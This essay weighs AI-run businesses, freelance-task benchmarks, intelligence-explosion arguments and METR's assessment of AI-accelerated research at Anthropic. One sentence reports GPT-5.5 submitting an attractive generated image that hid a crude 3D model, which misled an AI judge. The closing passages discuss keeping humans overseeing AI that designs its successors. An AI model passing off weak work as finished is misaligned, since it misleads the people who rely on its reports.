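Taking over a business that already has customers may be easier for AI than starting one. The start-up Skyfall AI bought three small businesses and had its AI system, Steve, run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported in November that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7% at one business, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures don't show whether either business made a profit, and a large percentage increase is easier to achieve when revenue starts low. Skyfall AI says a human owner still sets the direction and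 makes the critical decisions.

### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done, such as a floor plan, an advertisement or a jewellery design. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

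When the test began in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better.

The set-up gave the agents a lot of help. They worked for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each result before the judges saw it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent all of that each time, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150/0.158), compared with the freelancers' average charge of $633. Someone would also have to check the results to find the good ones.

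Checking AI agents' work is hard. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as people did. Unlike a proof checker in mathematics, an AI judge has much the same weaknesses as the agents whose work it checks.

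The agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. They easily did some work that takes a person hours, but had difficulty transcribing a short piece of music. Still, every project came with a written brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score on tasks this self-contained would not show that AI can do a whole profession, where people often have to find out what the client wants. The test also leaves out work that requires contact with clients or physical labour, and work whose success takes a long time to judge.

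### Companies with almost no staff

Some founders now use agents in place of most employees. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes two entrepreneurs who built two automated biology laboratories, then put an agent in charge of building a third with about $500,000. The agent buys instruments and instructs contractors, while other agents run experiments at the level of an undergraduate course. An investor told the newspaper that another start-up had a drug in animal tests and no employees, and that AI agents had driven the choice of disease, the research and the trial design.

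If that account is right, AI did work that a biotechnology company would normally give to a team of specialists. The account is not evidence of whether the drug works. A company without employees can still depend on many people, since somebody has to make the drug and look after the animals.

Most such companies are tiny. According to Kommersant's *Бизнес берут в свои руки*, China has more than seven million of these one-person companies, and a Chinese business incubator found that over half earn less than $1,000 a month. A Russian researcher told the newspaper that AI services grow well until annual revenue reaches about 10 million roubles (roughly $100,000), after which people become cheaper again. He gave no cost figures, but economic models of AI firms predict a similar limit as long as agents coordinate poorly.

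### The people behind AI-run businesses

People are still legally responsible in these cases. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop and employs its workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Fortune (2026) reports that one of its founders speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but people still do the physical work. Luna's clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt almost as if he were running the shop himself, with an AI that kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave customers alone.

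The businesses are also small and new. About a fifth of new American businesses run by people close within a year, and nobody has given a human manager the same lease, budget and instructions as Luna. A fair trial would run several matching shops for a few years, some managed by AI and some by people, and count the cost of every human intervention.

Even that would not test whether an AI can run a large organisation. A large company has established customers, suppliers and procedures, so an AI that took charge of one would avoid most of the problems that Luna and Mona failed to solve. It would face others, such as persuading thousands of employees to change how they work.

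## Organisations that improve themselves

The most common answer to Benthall was that organisations can't rewrite themselves the way an AI can. In the discussion under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, one commenter argued that an AI could improve explosively because it could change its own source code or build a better successor. A company can replace its employees and change who reports to whom, but it can't change how their minds work.

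Benthall replied that organisations improve their own means of thinking all the time. Some software companies write their own issue tracker, a program for recording faults and deciding who will fix them. A better tracker helps them find faults in everything they write, including the tracker. Another commenter gave the example of Eclipse, a program for writing software, whose developers use it to write Eclipse. The developers of Git, which tracks changes to a program's code, use it for Git's own code.

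Critics accepted these examples but noted that each loop depends on people. Git doesn't rewrite its own code, and nobody plans to redesign its developers. Benthall answered that the developers do change, because they have to learn each new feature, and that an AI can't directly rewrite its hardware either. But training people is less reliable than editing a program. A programmer who knows how to protect a website against a common attack will still occasionally forget to do it, while a corrected program does it every time.

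Organisations and AI can therefore both use one improvement to make the next. The dispute is about how much each improvement adds to the ones that follow.

### Why the threshold is one

One commenter compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. The commenter thought that each improvement a company makes leads to much less than one further improvement of equal size, while each improvement an AI makes could lead to more than one.

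Suppose the first improvement is worth one point, and each improvement leads to another that is either 0.9 or 1.1 times as large:

| | 0.9 times as large | 1.1 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 1 | 1 |
| After 10 more rounds | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| After 50 more rounds | 0.005 | 117 |
| Total of all 51 improvements | 9.95 | 1,281 |

With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds ten points, however long the process continues, but with a factor of 1.1 it grows without limit unless something lowers the factor.

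An organisation below the threshold can keep improving, because it also gets new ideas from outside. If each improvement leads to another worth 0.9 times as much, an outside idea eventually brings ten times its own value. At a factor of 0.99, it brings a hundred times its value. Self-improvement could therefore make an organisation far more powerful before the factor reaches one.

The speed of improvement also depends on how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.1, improvements double in size about every seven rounds. This takes about seven years if a round lasts a year, as it might when a company reorganises its departments, but less than two months if a round lasts a week.

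Another commenter replied that some companies grow exponentially, and that the world economy does too, at a few percent a year. But companies also grow by borrowing money and hiring people, so their growth doesn't show that they are above the threshold. A third commenter argued that if organisations could easily make themselves much more powerful, some would have done so already. That is reasonable evidence about the methods organisations had in 2012, but not about an organisation whose AI can do research.

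### UberTool

Muehlhauser referred Benthall to an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2008 blog post, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for money. It has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to keep the best versions for its own developers and, once the tools are good enough, to emerge from secrecy with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

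He thought such bursts of mutual improvement were real but usually ended quickly. He wrote that no more than three in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He also discussed a real laboratory with a similar plan. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's team developed the computer mouse and early ways of linking and editing documents on a screen, partly to make itself better at inventing tools. Other people adopted many of the team's ideas, but it never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

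Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. They helped people handle text, but people still had to think of the next invention with the same brains. This explains why UberTool would have failed in the 1960s, and it implies that the plan might work for a company whose tools do the thinking. Hanson expected even such a company to depend on thousands of tools and ideas from others, so improvements would spread through the economy instead of building up in one place.

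### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that progress per researcher had fallen in one field after another. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, used this finding to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, while the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad granted that AI would learn everything already known in a field more easily than people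 do. But he argued that the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

He had four other objections:

- Claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence.
- A process can only go as fast as its slowest step, and some steps may resist being speeded up.
- Growth eventually meets physical limits, such as heat, the cost of chip factories and the size of atoms.
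- Computing power grows much faster than the abilities it produces. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also examined two well-known arguments for explosive growth. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines, and gave the computing pioneer Alan Turing as an example. Thorstad replied that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern will last. Bostrom assumed that chips improved at a steady rate with roughly constant effort, which would mean that progress gets easier as machines get better. The 18-fold rise in effort contradicts his assumption.

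The evidence from chess and Go programs that abilities lag behind computing power is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cited research in which exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in the programs' Elo ratings. But each extra 400 Elo points makes a player's odds against the same opponent about ten times better, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

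The chip figures don't rule out explosive growth either. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. A chip can't do research by itself, so denser chips didn't automatically produce a matching increase in research. If they had, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

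An AI also doesn't have to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people to overtake organisations. Thorstad argued against growth that lasts a very long time, so most of what he wrote is consistent with a burst of growth that multiplied AI's abilities a few times over and then stopped.

### Returns to software research

Software improvements could close the feedback loop that chip improvements left open. If engineers halve the computing an AI needs, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. If the AI can do everything human AI researchers do, each extra copy is an additional researcher. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether progress would then accelerate without new hardware.

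In this kind of model, the answer depends on a number *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). But after each doubling there are twice as many AI researchers at work, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder ideas and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, doublings get faster, and below 1 they get slower. If the first doubling takes six months:

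| Value of *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 32 years |
| 1 | the same time | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | less than 1 month |

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, one analysis found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, and another found that the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running models. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which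 would put *r* above 1.

The estimate is very uncertain. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2, so either a rapid acceleration or a slowdown is possible. The method also measures research effort by counting people, but AI companies gave those people much more computing power for experiments over the same period. If that computing power caused much of the progress, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimate implies.

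Eth and Davidson addressed both this obstacle and the months it takes to train each new model. They argued that more efficient software also lets experiments and training need less compute, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. The acceleration would still have to end at some point, because a value of 1.2, taken literally, would fit an infinite number of doublings into less than five years.

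The loop would also start late, because as long as people still do part of the research, the time they take limits the overall speed-up, however many copies of the AI system are running (Amdahl's law).

### Limits from data

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a 2017 reply to Bostrom's book, Benthall argued more specifically that an agent can't learn much about the world just by rewriting itself. A prediction depends on the agent's starting assumptions, the data it has and how well it does the calculation. Rewriting its code can improve the calculation, but it can't supply new data, and without data the agent has no good reason to prefer different assumptions.

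For example, suppose a coin has come up heads in seven of ten flips, and the agent began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The correct estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is then 8/12, or two-thirds. A better algorithm can't improve on this estimate without more data, such as another thousand flips. Benthall concluded that fears of an AI rapidly making itself superintelligent were misplaced and that policy should concentrate on who can collect and store data.

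If he is right, organisations with many customers, sensors or laboratories have a source of new observations that an isolated AI can't create for itself. The argument is strongest in fields such as medicine and politics, and weaker in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a stored copy of the internet and no new observations. An AI might also learn much more from existing data than people have. An AI that can run experiments, or whose developer can buy data, isn't limited to rewriting itself.

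### Limits from hard problems

Benthall had raised another possible limit in 2012. Some problems take an enormous time to solve even with the best algorithm, so an AI that kept improving its algorithms would eventually have nothing left to gain. Another commenter argued that most problems in AI are of this kind. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem with *n* variables, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

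Mathematicians have proved some limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, any method that sorts a long list by comparing two items at a time needs roughly n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case. But for most of the hard problems that matter here, they have only conjectured limits. In October 2026, AI refuted one of the most important of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As an invented example, if the number of steps needed to solve a problem with n variables grew like 2 to the power of √n, a computer that could handle 10,000 variables would be able to handle about 12,100 after becoming a thousand times faster.

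The refutation shows that experts can be wrong about where the limits are, and that AI can find improvements most experts thought impossible. It doesn't show that self-improvement is easy, and the new algorithms may be too slow for practical use. But these limits usually concern perfect solutions to the hardest version of a problem, which AI developers rarely need.

Any limit that does hold applies equally to an AI and to a company running the same algorithm. It could stop AI from improving indefinitely, but it wouldn't keep organisations level with AI before AI reached that limit.

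### METR's study of Anthropic

AI companies already use AI to build better AI, so researchers can observe self-improvement by studying them. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks from August to October, METR examined internal data on staffing, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

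One estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The main measure was an index combining scores from many tests. Since October 2025, it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

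The result depends on how the scores are analysed and which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

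METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have worked 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow.

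One of those factors may have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so about half of METR's comparison period came before it. The arrival of reasoning models could therefore make the later pace look faster even if AI did not help with the research.

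Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The lower and higher figures could still both be right, since by Amdahl's law, speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold only doubles the overall pace.

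METR had already criticised this sort of evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check much of the study because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

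Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

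Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be advancing quickly, though alarming regulators would not have helped the sale. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the companies do give it free access to their models.

### Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's figures

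Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company said in a stock-market filing in early November that it might soon reach this threshold, but had not identified any current model as exceeding it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, so the announcement is mainly a forecast rather than a new measurement.

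In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind put down to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

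About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This figure doesn't by itself show how much time AI saved, because the person might have spent a minute on a change or a whole day.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or the help may have been valuable without speeding up the company's usual rate of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company can need more and more help just to keep the same pace.

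The two companies' results are hard to compare, since each used its own index and neither published all its data. If both results are right, access to advanced AI doesn't guarantee that an organisation will speed up. As with earlier computers, the benefit may depend on how the organisation uses AI.

### Fewer people in the loop

Benthall could fairly cite Anthropic as an example of his argument. It is a group of people with computers who are improving the system they think with, and what they have already built speeds up that work. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that little of the progress came from AI working entirely alone. An organisation can therefore gain from self-improvement without handing the whole process to an AI.

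His critics could use the same case to support their 2012 claim that people would be the bottleneck. Anthropic's gains have come from giving more of the work to AI, while its researchers' brains are no faster than before. METR saw signs that fully autonomous research would soon matter more. It found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its assessment of the bottlenecks had changed several times. If AI takes over the remaining human steps, the speed-up could grow sharply, but less and less of it would come from people and AI working together.

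thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. They could be much harder if they involve choosing a research direction or judging results that no test can score.

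Only a few organisations have this self-improvement loop. A hospital or a ministry can rent the resulting model, but can't use it to redesign itself in the same way. AI companies also keep their strongest models for internal use, at least for a time, much as Hanson imagined UberTool would. Unlike UberTool, they have close competitors doing the same thing, and they sell slightly older versions to everyone else.

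A company may also choose to keep people in the loop. Anthropic has said that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change to preserve that oversight. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Human checks can catch a mistake or a dangerous goal before it passes to the next model, but checking takes time, and a competitor that dropped the checks could move ahead.
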